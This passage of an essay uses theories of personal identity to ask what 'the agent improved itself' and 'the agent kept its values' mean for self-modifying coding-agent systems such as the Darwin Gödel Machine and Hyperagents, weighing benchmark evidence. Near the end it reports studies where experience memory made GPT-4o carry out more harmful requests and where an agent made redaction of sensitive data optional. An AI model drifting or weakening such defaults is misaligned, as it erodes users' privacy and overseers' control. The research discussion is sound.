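That conclusion suits C and D, since each contributes something to H and could contribute more or less. Conflicts end differently, however, because a program can't half replace a file in the way that a person can be half as fond of red hair. The model that merges the variants therefore usually has to choose one mechanism or leave both out. In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined most closely, the main mechanisms of 25 of the 41 eligible proposals were included in a merged agent. A variant whose mechanism the model leaves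 out has no more of a future than one that the DGM discards.

ELITE may be closer to Parfit's exam student, who briefly divides his mind and then reunites it. It is natural to call him one person throughout, because the division served a single purpose and he used both results. ELITE's variants similarly come from one set of proposals and exist only for the next agent to draw on. The description "one agent that briefly branches" is therefore more plausible for ELITE than for the DGM, where C and D could each start a separate line and never contribute to a common successor.

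ELITE keeps only one line, though. Ren, Rong and colleagues suggest adding an archive of earlier agents to preserve alternative paths. Some of ELITE's branches would then stay separate permanently, and the comparison with the student would no longer apply to them.

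## The view that the agent is the current best variant

People usually take only one agent from an archive, however many it holds. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, treat this selection as part of the task, since a search that produces a tree of scaffolds must still return a single agent. The headline score is the best variant's, and that is the version a developer would release. When Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, tested whether their gains carried over to other language models, they re-ran the improved scaffolds the search had found, not the whole tree.

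In everyday use, "the agent" probably means the best variant, which in the example was R at first, then B, then C. This could mean that the best variant is the original agent, which has survived its edits and now scores 45%. It could also mean that "the agent" is a title that different nodes hold in turn, like "the champion". The two readings are easy to confuse because "the agent" refers to the same node at any given moment on both.

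### The closest continuer

The first reading needs a theory that allows one of several successors to be the original. Nozick (1981), in *Personal Identity Through Time*, argued that something survives as its closest continuer. A continuer's properties must grow out of the original's, so if molecules happened to form an exact copy of a dying woman, the copy would resemble her but not continue her. To be the original, a continuer must also be close enough to it and closer than any rival. If two continuers tie, neither is the original, which no longer exists. For Cain and Abel, the theory therefore gives the same answer as Parfit's 1984 book.

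Nozick calls the theory a schema because the respects in which closeness matters depend on the kind of thing. If performance is the relevant respect for coding agents, a variant that scores much higher than its ancestor is less close to it, since closeness is a kind of likeness. By this measure, R's closest descendant is E, which scores 29%, and C is the furthest away. Closeness of code need not favour the best variant either. If the edit that made C replaced a tenth of B's lines and the edit that made D replaced a fiftieth, D is the closer continuer.

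B also stays in the archive unchanged, so B itself is a closer continuer of B than any of its children. Nozick likewise holds that when someone duplicates a person's body, that person continues to exist and the duplicate is not her. On his theory the original agent is still R, at 30%.

The DGM variant without an archive suits the theory better, because the child replaces its parent. The two still coexist while the child is tested, and Nozick discusses a similar human case, in which surgeons transplant half of an ill person's brain into a new body and the old body lingers for an hour or for two weeks. Noonan (2003) distinguishes two versions of the theory that treat this case differently. On the local version, the old body is the closest continuer while it lasts, so the person dies with it. Nozick thought it unfair for someone to be "doomed by an echo of his former self". The global version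 favours the longer-lived continuer, so the person survives in the new body if the overlap is short, but not if it lasts three years.

On the global version of the theory, the child does become the agent in the variant without an archive. Oddly, the child takes its test during the overlap, so it earns its score before it is the agent. Nozick saw the same difficulty with crimes. The person in the new body might break the law during the overlap and then argue that whoever exists afterwards was not there. In the DGM itself, the parent normally outlasts the test, and the parent is the agent on both versions of the theory.

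### Whether a rival can make a difference

Bernard Williams argued that whether a later person is the same person as an earlier one can depend only on those two and the relations between them. Noonan calls this the Only x and y principle. Williams imagined Charles, who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, and then a second man, Robert, who seems to remember it equally well. They can't both be Fawkes. But if only Robert's presence stops Charles from being Fawkes, then whether Charles is Fawkes depends on a third person, which the principle rules out. Williams concluded that Charles would not have been Fawkes even without Robert.

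Nozick replied with an example based on the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. In his version, the Circle has twenty members, and three of them keep meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead and declare that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine members have been meeting in America, and they accept that the American group is the Circle and that theirs is an offshoot. The events in Istanbul are the same whether or not the American group exists, so the American group's existence seems to decide whether the Istanbul group is the Circle.

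Williams was not persuaded by Nozick's theory, though he allowed that it could be correct in a 1982 reply to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books. He objected that Nozick had not explained the conviction that a closest continuer is not necessarily enough, which Williams thought was deeply entrenched in everyday thinking. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) defends the theory's claim that identity can depend on people other than the two being compared. He argues that the theory is meant to solve a problem that no account confined to those two people can solve.

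Williams had also asked why someone's reason to fear for a future person should depend on whether a better claimant had died. Nozick answered that people care especially about their closest continuer, or about each of the continuers tied for closest. Someone about to divide therefore has no reason to pay to have one successor removed, although this would make the other identical to him. Noonan objects that this answer describes the attitude without explaining it.

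Noonan's answer to the Vienna Circle example is more useful here. He thinks the Istanbul group claimed a title in 1943 and found out in 1945 that its claim had been wrong. Whether a group deserves a title can depend on other groups, but this does not make the group's identity depend on them.

Noonan adds an objection based on the ship of Theseus. Workers replace every plank of a ship, and a rival puts the old planks back together, so there are now two ships. On a theory like Nozick's, the repaired ship is the original, but the reassembled one would have been the original if it had no competitor. The theory therefore implies that the reassembled ship is a new ship that would never have existed without the repaired one. Noonan finds this absurd, since the old planks would have been treated the same way in either case.

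The best-variant view has a more serious problem than Nozick's theory, which at least makes identity depend on how closely each candidate continues the original. If the original agent is whichever node scores highest, C can stop being that agent because a node on another branch scores higher on a test, whatever that node's code looks like. C would then have to be a different agent, one that would not have existed if the other node had scored slightly lower.

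### An office and its holders

This problem doesn't arise if "the agent" is a title. A runner can lose a world record while asleep because someone in another country runs faster, and nobody thinks this changes who she is.

*Role and individual interpretations of change predicates* (Sweetser 1997) discusses a similar ambiguity in descriptions of change. "The president keeps getting younger" can mean that one person is ageing backwards (the individual reading) or that each new president is younger than the last (the role reading). "The best agent keeps getting better" has the same two readings, but here the individual reading is not absurd, because some programs do improve, so a listener has no cue that the speaker meant the role.

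Sweetser (1996) also describes a case that fits neither reading. A professor who teaches 20-year-olds every year might say that the students keep getting younger, because the standard of comparison has changed. Likewise, if researchers switched to harder tasks, people might say that the best agent had got worse, although nobody had edited it and no other node had replaced it.

The role reading also fits how people use "is". If everyday sameness is relative to a time, as Moyer argues, "C is the agent" could be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without any change in C.

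But only the holder of a title can edit a file, so the second reading leaves open what kind of thing the holder is. It could be a node, as on the node view, or a whole line of descent. Noonan favours something like the line view for persons, holding that every sufficiently strong line of continuity is the history of some person, whatever happens on other lines, and that the only question between rival candidates is which one gets the name. On this view, the example would contain seven overlapping agents, and "the agent" would name the one whose line currently ends at the best node.

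### The title passes to another branch

Suppose the outer loop now picks F, which scores 20%, and F produces G, which scores 50%. G replaces C as the current best variant. G does not descend from C, and their last common ancestor is the root, so G contains none of the edits that made B and C.

| Latest change of holder | Holder | Scores of successive holders (%) | Scores along the holder's own line (%) |
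|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | R | 30 | 30 |
| B passes R | B | 30, 40 | 30, 40 |
| C passes B | C | 30, 40, 45 | 30, 40, 45 |
| G passes C | G | 30, 40, 45, 50 | 30, 20, 20, 50 |

Until G appears, the last two columns match, so it makes no practical difference whether "the agent" refers to a title or to one continuing thing. After that, they differ on most of the run. The title holders' scores rise at every step, while the scores in G's own line drop to 20% and stay there for two generations.

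Anyone who says that the best variant continues the original agent now has to revise the agent's past. If the agent is G, it went through A and F, so it was at 20% halfway through the run, and people who said then that it had reached 45% were wrong. Another jump could change the agent's past again, so its score in the middle of the run would depend on when the researchers' funding ran out.

The alternative is to keep B and C in the agent's past and say that the agent jumps from C to G. Nozick considers ways of tracing a thing through time that allow jumps. One of them selects, at each moment, whatever then continues the original most closely, which may involve "considerable hopping". But this method would not select G. If each edit replaces 4% of the lines, G keeps about 88% of the root's code, while C keeps about 92% and the stored root keeps all of it.

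Another of Nozick's methods allows a jump only when a path ends. The thing then resumes from the nearest earlier point that has another continuer. If someone deleted C, this would lead back to B, which is still stored, rather than across to G. Nozick also requires the earlier stage to be the later one's closest predecessor, and G's closest predecessor is F. Nothing in G came from C, so G is not C's continuer at all.

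On the title reading, earlier statements about the best variant need no revision. C held the title until G's test, so "the best variant scores 45%" was true when people said it. G's later win doesn't change that, even though G comes from another branch.

The practical difference between the two readings depends on the outer loop. SICA always edits the best variant so far, so each new best variant is a child of the previous one unless a retest changes the ranking. The successive best variants then form one line of descent, and it is at least consistent to treat them as a single improving agent. In the DGM, the line of descent to the final winner can include variants that were not the best when they were created. In its SWE-bench run, two variants on that line scored below their parents, which were still in the archive, so neither can have been the best at the time.

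### Sampling error and the title

So far the example has treated each score as exact. If a node's true success rate is p and it attempts n tasks, the standard error of its score, which is roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

`√(p × (1 − p) / n)`

Zhang and colleagues test stronger nodes on more tasks, so some scores in an archive are more precise than others. The table gives the standard errors for the DGM's three task totals on SWE-bench, for a node with a true success rate of 50%. The last column is for two such nodes tested independently.

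| Tasks per node | Standard error of one score (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

G leads C by five points, which is three tasks out of 60. Even if their true rates are 50% and 45%, C would do at least as well as G in about one in three retests on 60 tasks each. With 200 tasks each, this would still happen about one time in six. Each node would have to be tested on about 800 tasks for the lead to be twice its standard error, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

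Comparisons are usually more precise when both nodes attempt the same tasks. Suppose B solved 24 of 60 tasks and C solved 27 of the same 60, with six solved only by C and three only by B. If each of those nine could as easily have gone the other way, the standard error of the difference is √9, or three tasks. With independent tests it would have been more than five. C's lead of three tasks is one standard error, so even here it is doubtful that C is better than B.

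Fu and colleagues criticize HGM for drawing tasks at random for each node, because a node that happens to get easy tasks will score well by luck. They instead compare all their nodes on one fixed set of 50 Polyglot tasks. This removes that source of error, but a language model can still respond differently to the same task at random.

A retest can therefore move the title of best variant from G back to C, although nobody has edited either node. If the best variant is the original agent continued, the agent has moved too, and now has C's past instead of G's because of results on a few tasks. A title can move this way without difficulty, but people need to say which title they mean. If it belongs to the node with the highest recorded score, G held it until the retest and C holds it now. If it belongs to the node with the highest true rate, nobody knows for certain which node holds it, and a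 retest may show that an earlier announcement was mistaken.

### Rules for naming a winner

Darzi and colleagues state their selection rule exactly, and apply it to both their own search method and their version of HGM's. Every node they evaluate attempts the same tasks, either 48 from the programming benchmark HumanEval+ or 64 from Polyglot. The search returns the node that solves the most tasks, or the earliest of the tied nodes if there is a tie. The root remains eligible, so a run in which no edit helps can return the original agent.

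Without C and G, B and D would have tied at 40% in the example, and this rule would have returned B, the earlier of the two. On Nozick's theory, the original ceases to exist when two continuers tie. A title needs only a convention for breaking ties, and choosing the latest variant would work as well as choosing the earliest. Ties are probably common with 48 tasks, since each task is worth about two percentage points.

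Darzi and colleagues then test the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it. In twelve runs on HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the nodes their method returned solved an average of 87.0% of 100 such tasks, compared with 81.2% for the root. Another node in the same archive might have done better on those 100 tasks, but it would not have counted as the current best variant under the rule.

Fu and colleagues also choose the best node on a small set of tasks and report its result on a larger one. With Qwen3-30B as the coding model, the highest score on their 50 tasks rose from 16% to 38%, while the best node solved 31.1% of the full 225. Some of the gap between 38% and 31.1% may be luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

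A rule must also specify the benchmark, since choosing variants by their scores on one can reduce performance on others, as happened with ELITE's variants. An archive could easily have one best variant for Python repairs and another for Rust exercises. Boxing often has several champions at the same weight, each recognised by a different organisation, but the original agent could not be two nodes with different code.

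## What "the agent improved itself" means on each view

For "the agent improved itself" to be true, something must have got better, the same thing must have done the work, and the work must have caused the gain. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. A woman who has eye surgery ends up with better sight, but a surgeon did the work. A man who treats his own cold with vitamins feels better within a week, but he would probably have recovered anyway.

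The first two conditions depend on what counts as one agent, so whether they are met depends on the view. The third requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the edits, which researchers can do whatever they think an agent is.

### What got better in the example

R's two edits produced A, which scored 10 points lower than R, and B, which scored 10 points higher. A's only edit left the score unchanged, and B's three edits changed it by +5 (C), 0 (D) and −11 (E) points. On average, an edit lowered the score by 1 point. Yet the mean score in the archive rose from 30% to 32%, and the best score from 30% to 45%.

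| What "the agent" refers to | First score (%) | Last score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one node | Its own | The same | 0 |
| The line R–B–C | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| The line R–A–F | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| The whole tree, scored by its mean | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| The whole tree, scored by its best node | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Whichever node holds the title of best variant | 30 | 45 | +15 |

On the node view, the first condition fails for all seven agents because no node changes. B made one agent better than itself, one equal to it and one worse. A defender of the view can still say that some agents made better agents, but that compares parents with children, like saying that people are taller than their grandparents were.

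On the line view, the claim is true of some agents and false of others. The lines that end at B, C and D rose, those that end at A, E and F fell, and the one that ends at R stayed level. All seven began at 30%, so the average gain across the lines equals the gain in the archive's mean, two points. Someone who reports only C's line has picked the agent after seeing the scores.

The tree's gain depends on how we score it. Its best score rose by 15 points, but in an archive that keeps every working node, the best score can't fall unless someone retests a node. A rise in the best score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in a score that could also have fallen. This is also true if "the agent" means whichever variant currently holds the title of best.

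### How the mean can rise when edits lower scores

The archive's mean rose although the average edit lowered the score, because the outer loop chose B as a parent more often than A. An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. For one generation of parents and their children, it reads:

`change in mean = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + mean(w × d) / mean(w)`

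Here z is a parent's score, w is the number of its children, and d is the mean score of its children minus its own score. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when parents with higher scores have more children. The first term measures selection, and the second measures the change between parent and child.

| Parent | Score, z | Children, w | Mean score of the children | Difference, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
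| A | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 38 | −2 |

The two parents average 30% and their four children average 33.5%, a rise of 3.5 points. The covariance is the average of (−1) × (−10) and 1 × 10, which is 10. Dividing by the mean number of children, two, gives +5. For the second term, the average of 1 × 0 and 3 × (−2) is −3, and dividing by two gives −1.5.

The +5 would have occurred without any edits. If A had produced one exact copy of itself and B had produced three, the copies would have averaged 35%. The outer loop, a program that no edit can change, produced this gain, and the edits then lowered the average by 1.5 points. Crediting the agents with the whole 3.5-point rise therefore credits them with a gain that the outer loop produced.

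A and B stay in the archive beside their children, so we can count every stored node as one of its own successors, with a difference of zero. The mean then rises from 30% for R, A and B to 32% for all seven nodes, with selection contributing about +2.9 points and the edits about −0.9.

The equation is only arithmetic, so it holds for any scores and cannot explain them. Suppose B's 40% was partly luck. The loop would choose B because of that luck, and B's children would tend to score lower even if the edits did nothing. The second term would then count that drop as an effect of the edits. Retesting B alongside its children would reduce this problem.

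The edits can still be useful when the second term is negative. Selection can only copy agents that already exist, and copying A and B would never have produced a node at 45%. Someone who wants one good agent can accept many bad edits to get the one that made C.

### How picking the best score exaggerates a gain

Reports of self-improvement usually compare the root with the best node, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose forty agents all have a true success rate of 20%, so no edit has made any difference, and each attempts 60 tasks. The highest scorer will solve about 19 tasks on average, or about 32%. Someone could then report that the agent had improved itself from 20% to 32%.

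The DGM's result on SWE-bench is too good for this explanation. If each agent's true success rate were 20%, the chance that even one of forty would solve 30 of 60 tasks would be about one in 100,000. The 50.0% score is also probably based on more than 60 tasks, because under the staged testing that Zhang and colleagues used, the winner should have attempted 200.

The scores for two reduced versions of the DGM, 39.0% and 23.0%, also suggest a total of 200 tasks, because they correspond to 78 and 46 tasks out of 200 but to no whole number out of 60. If all forty unimproved agents attempted 200 tasks, the best score would be only about 26%. Some luck still carries over into the DGM's figure, because the 60 tasks that qualify a node for the longer test also count towards its final score.

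On Polyglot, the best node's lead over the root shrank from 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search to 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The best node's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. The root's score barely moved, from 14.0% to 14.2%, since nobody had chosen the root for doing well on the 50 tasks. Luck may not be the only reason the lead shrank. The edits responded to failures on those 50 tasks, so the best node's code may suit them better than it suits the rest.

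Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a more serious case in automated searches for scaffolds that solve competition maths problems. The searches scored each scaffold on three passes through the problems. The chosen scaffolds did much worse on the test problems, where they all scored lower than a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote among several answers.

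Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times and found that their scores fell, which suggests that the scaffolds had been chosen partly by luck. After this check, the researchers estimated a 49% probability that ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary search, would outperform a baseline that samples scaffolds independently from a language model and keeps the best.

One remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and score it on another, as Darzi and colleagues do. They set up their method with 96 early edits to the root and its first children, and they also report the best of these, which is a useful baseline for the long search. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the best early edit scored 82.8%, 4.2 points below the node the long search returned.

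With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the node from the long search scored 86.6%, the best early edit 85.1% and the root 82.3%. The node's 1.5-point lead over the best early edit had a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.7, so it is uncertain whether the later generations added anything in that setting.

For the DGM, the most convincing evidence that something got better comes from testing nodes on a benchmark their run didn't use. Zhang and colleagues tested the best node from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of the tasks, about twice the root's 14.2%. Luck on SWE-bench can't explain that lead. The best node from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench against the root's 20.0%, a smaller lead that could be chance.

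### What the DGM loses without its parts

To test the third condition, we need to know how the run would have gone without some part of the work. Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions.

| Version | What edits the code | Which node becomes the parent | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent | Any node in the archive | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Root as permanent editor | The root | Any node in the archive | 39.0 | 28.0 |
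| Only the latest version kept | The parent | The latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always editing the best | The parent | The best node so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The root scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot, so the version that kept only its latest agent gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. This is awkward for ordinary language, because "the agent improved itself" sounds most natural for this version, which never branches, yet it improved little.

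Always editing the best node did far better than keeping the latest version, but still finished about ten points behind the full DGM on SWE-bench and eight behind on Polyglot. In these runs, the larger gains came from keeping old nodes available, including ones that looked mediocre. Being able to return to old nodes also makes "the agent" hard to identify.

The full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the two simpler versions, one with the root as permanent editor and one that kept only the latest version. The full run may have cost more partly because it produced more agents worth testing, and testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. In the full run, 51.3% of the new agents could edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two. If all the runs had 80 iterations, that is 41 working agents against 26.

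Still, these figures don't show what the permanent-editor version would have reached with another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues write that its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests the extra money would not have closed the gap.

The only repeat runs reported are for the full DGM on Polyglot. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's 38.0% was probably not a lucky run. The spread of the reduced versions is unknown, as is the spread of any version on SWE-bench. The 11-point gap between the full DGM and the permanent editor on SWE-bench is probably more than sampling error over 200 tasks, but some of it could be variation between runs.

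### Who improved whom

In the permanent-editor version, one line of the pseudocode changes:

`c ← g0.modify(p)`

The root, g0, edits a copy of the parent p to produce the child c. Zhang and colleagues call this the DGM without self-improvement. The archive still grows as a tree, and the best score on SWE-bench still nearly doubles. The only difference from the full DGM is that better agents do not write the next edits.

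If the same seven nodes had come from such a run, R would have written B and later edited a copy of B to make C. The views disagree about whether the thing that improved also made the changes.

| View | Full DGM | Root as permanent editor |
|---|---|---|
| Node | No. B wrote C, a different agent | No. R wrote C, a different agent |
| Line of descent | Yes. An earlier stage of C's line wrote the next stage | Only at first. R wrote B, but the stored R that wrote C is on another line |
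| Whole tree | Yes. One part wrote another | Yes. One part wrote all the others |
| Best variant | Only when the holder writes its own successor | Only while R holds the title |

The entry for lines assumes that there are seven lines, so the stored R is no longer on C's line once B exists. When this later R edits a copy of B, an agent that shared C's first stage is helping C's line from outside. If we counted four lines instead, R would belong to all of them and could not help any of them from outside.

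So the line view comes closest to what Zhang and colleagues meant by self-improvement. Both versions are true on the tree view, since the editor and the edited code are always parts of one tree, but false on the node view. Defenders of the node view can still say that the experiment tested whether nodes that are better at coding are also better at writing their successors, but that description doesn't involve the idea of a self.

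With the root agent as the permanent editor, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 39.0%, which is 19 of the 30 points the full system gained. On Polyglot, the same setup gained 14 of the full system's 24 points. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no improved editor. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the best available estimate of what improved editors added in the DGM.

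Even in the full DGM, the editing node had help from the model that diagnosed failures and the outer loop that chose parents. How much outside help is compatible with "itself" depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a change that an agent's own activity induces, and their formula can be simplified to:

`A(t+1) = U( A(1), …, A(t), E(t) )`

A(t) is the agent, model and scaffold together, at step t. E(t) is a signal the agent produces by acting, such as a log of its failures, and U is the rule that turns the signal into a lasting change. Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways the change can happen. The agent can supply experience that another procedure learns from, or it can make the change itself.

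The first way is easy to satisfy. Even the permanent-editor version might qualify if the root works from the failures of the parent it is editing, because the parent's own activity then guides the change to its code. The formula also assumes an answer to the question of identity, since it includes only one agent and its history at each step, much as the line view does. It has no index for branches, so it can't describe B's three children as three different continuations of B.

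Ren and colleagues also describe an older dispute over credit. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. In the DGM, automatic tests do much of this work, but people chose the tests and wrote the loop that runs them.

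Under Xie's stricter condition, an improvement counts as a machine's own only if the rules that produce its successors are part of the machine and its successors inherit them. The rules may stay fixed while the machine builds a successor, which can then receive revised rules. The DGM meets this condition only in part. Its nodes inherit the tools they edit with, but the diagnosis step, the tests and the choice of parents are outside the nodes.

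### When the editing procedure can change

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) moved more of these rules inside the agent. Jenny Zhang, who also led the work on the DGM, and her colleagues wanted to remove the assumption that an agent that is better at its tasks is also better at modifying itself. The assumption is doubtful even for coding, where a node's own score only weakly predicts its descendants' scores, and there is little reason to accept it for a task such as reviewing papers.

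A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent can read the earlier agents and their test results, and it decides what to change without a separate, fixed diagnosis step. The outer loop still chooses the parents and runs the tests.

The researchers ran each method five times and report the median. The change made no clear difference in coding. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the new system raised the score from 14% to 34%, compared with 38% for the original DGM. It did much better in two other fields, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing reward functions to train a simulated robot.

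| Version | Paper review, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |

On paper review, the initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to state "accept" or "reject" properly. The lead over the hand-adapted DGM was also not statistically significant. The results support the conclusion that the editable procedure did about as well as one that people had tailored to the field, and much better than one that could not change.

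A further experiment, in *Hyperagents* by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether the editor itself had improved. It uses a measure they define, called imp@k. A meta agent receives a starting task agent and produces up to k new ones, and the score is how far the best of them exceeds the starting agent on test tasks. The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so the score reflects how well it improves other agents.

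Hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics were given a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems, with k set at 50. Each half of a hyperagent was also transferred separately.

| What the researchers transferred | Gain after 50 new agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
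| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence that something had got better at improving agents, and that the skill was not specific to papers or robots. But each transferred meta agent worked as a permanent editor, as the root did in the reduced DGM. A defender of the node view can therefore say that the later meta agents were better editors than the initial one, without mentioning any self.

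To say that an agent improved its own ability to improve, we need to trace a line back through the earlier runs. Each meta agent in those runs wrote its successor, so the line view again supports the claim. Hyperagents also have a stronger case than the DGM under Xie's condition, because their successors inherit the procedure that will produce the next generation. But in the main experiments, the tests and the choice of parents are still outside the machine.

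Some of the inherited code weakens the separation between branches. One meta agent added a program that tracks scores across generations. Another addition, a memory of past results and plans, includes a note that compares two earlier generations and proposes combining the critical reasoning of the first with the balance of the second. If those generations were on different branches, the resulting edit would use lessons from both. That would give the tree view some of the exchange between parts that it lacks in the DGM.

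The effect on final performance is less certain in longer runs. After 200 iterations on the grading task, runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from the initial agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, which is consistent with these two figures.

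In another run, the researchers combined a transferred meta agent with the human-written grader ProofAutoGrader. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. "The agent improved itself" is true at best of the combination, because the grader got better, but the meta agent that edited it came from elsewhere.

### Better scaffolds or more attempts

A higher score can also come from more computation. Someone who takes an exam five times and hands in the best paper will probably do better than an equally knowledgeable person who takes it once. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether this explains the gains from evolving a harness, or scaffold. They compared several ways of spending the same budget on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

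The budget allowed five attempts at each task. One method made five independent attempts with the original scaffold, and another made five in sequence, each using a summary of the previous attempt. A third method, harness evolution, revised one scaffold over five rounds, using evidence from all the tasks. A fourth revised the scaffold separately for each task. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

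| Method | No tests available, pass@1 (%) | Tests available, pass@1 (%) | Tests available, pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | not applicable |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold revised for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

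Pass@1 measures whether a single answer is correct, and pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five answers is correct. For the independent attempts, the two are the same when tests are available, because the tests can be used to pick out a correct answer. 82.0% is therefore an unfair comparison for a scaffold that gets only one try.

The other comparisons are harder to explain away. Without tests, the evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the original. With tests, it raised pass@1 by only about two points, although a better scaffold ought to succeed more often on a single try. Even when one correct answer in five was enough, five attempts with successive scaffolds solved fewer tasks than five with the original. In the harness study, Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain came from repeated attempts. They also found that the evolved scaffolds' advantage did not carry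 over well to tasks outside the search.

This does not show that the DGM's gain came from repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues tested a different method for five rounds, starting from a scaffold that already solved about two thirds of the tasks, whereas the DGM ran for 80 iterations from a deliberately simple root. Wang and colleagues also found that evolution helped on some games. At an equal budget, adapting the scaffold beat sequential attempts with a fixed one by 80% on the long puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. Such games give frequent feedback and leave a lot of room for improvement.

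*DarwinX* (2026), on another system that evolves scaffolds, offers evidence on the other side. With GPT-5.5 as the frozen model, its evolved scaffold solved 83.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminus-2, a neutral scaffold, solved 78.0% with the model set to higher reasoning effort. Compared with its starting version, the evolved scaffold's extra work was concentrated on the six tasks it newly solved, where it used 22 turns instead of 11 and about four times as many tokens. On the 69 tasks both versions solved, it used 13 turns instead of 12.

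The comparison with Terminus-2 does not match budgets, and the two scaffolds differ in other ways too. The six new successes also came where spending rose most, as we would expect if extra computation had produced them. But a scaffold that continues only when a task needs more work has gained a useful ability, because allowing more attempts at every task would add computation even where it isn't needed.

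An evolved scaffold can also be cheaper in the long run, because its owner pays for the search once and uses the result many times. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) reports such a calculation for GPT-5.5 and skills that the agent reuses from task to task. On the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, evolved skills raised accuracy by 2.29 points, while repeated independent attempts raised it by 1.86, even with the most generous scoring, which counts any correct attempt. The evolution took 2,750 model calls. Spread over n later uses, the cost per use is:

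`1 + 2,750 / n`

This comes to 11 calls per use with 275 uses and two with 2,750. The difference in accuracy was much larger on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, where evolved skills added 35.23 points and repeated attempts added 4.27. So the results of equal-budget comparisons vary widely with the task and also depend on how often someone will use the improved agent.

A better scaffold is hard to separate from more attempts in the DGM's best agents, because the edits that produced them include making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among the results. On the node view, a child with this feature is a new agent that works longer on each task, while on the line view, an agent has learned to try again. On both views, the root got one attempt where the later agent could have three, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents usually cost more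 to run. None of their reduced versions gives the root's code the same number of attempts and a model to choose among them. That control would show how much of the rise from 20% to 50% required further changes to the code.

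## What "the agent kept its values" means on each view

The claim that an agent kept its values is harder to check than the claim that it improved itself, which a test score can at least support. To check whether it kept its values, we have to decide both what a coding agent's values are and which thing is the agent.

### Where a coding agent's values could be

The agent's values could be the frozen model's dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse requests for malware. They could also include the contents of the scaffold, such as a prompt that instructs the agent to report only tests it has run, or a tool that hides private details by default. Someone might also count the score that the outer loop rewards.

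An edit can directly change only the scaffold. If every node runs on the same model, the model's dispositions trivially survive the edits, since the same weights will respond to the same text in the same way. But the scaffold supplies much of the text, so the nodes don't all receive the same text.

An agent's conduct can change even when its weights are frozen. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of past tasks without changing the models' weights. After GPT-4o had stored lessons from harmless web tasks, it carried out 51% of the harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 37%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the lessons themselves, rather than the longer prompt, seem to have made the model more willing to act.

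A change in the scaffold can also be easy to miss. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a tool that made redacting sensitive information optional, when it had been the default. Someone who compared only the agent's prompts before and after would not find this change.

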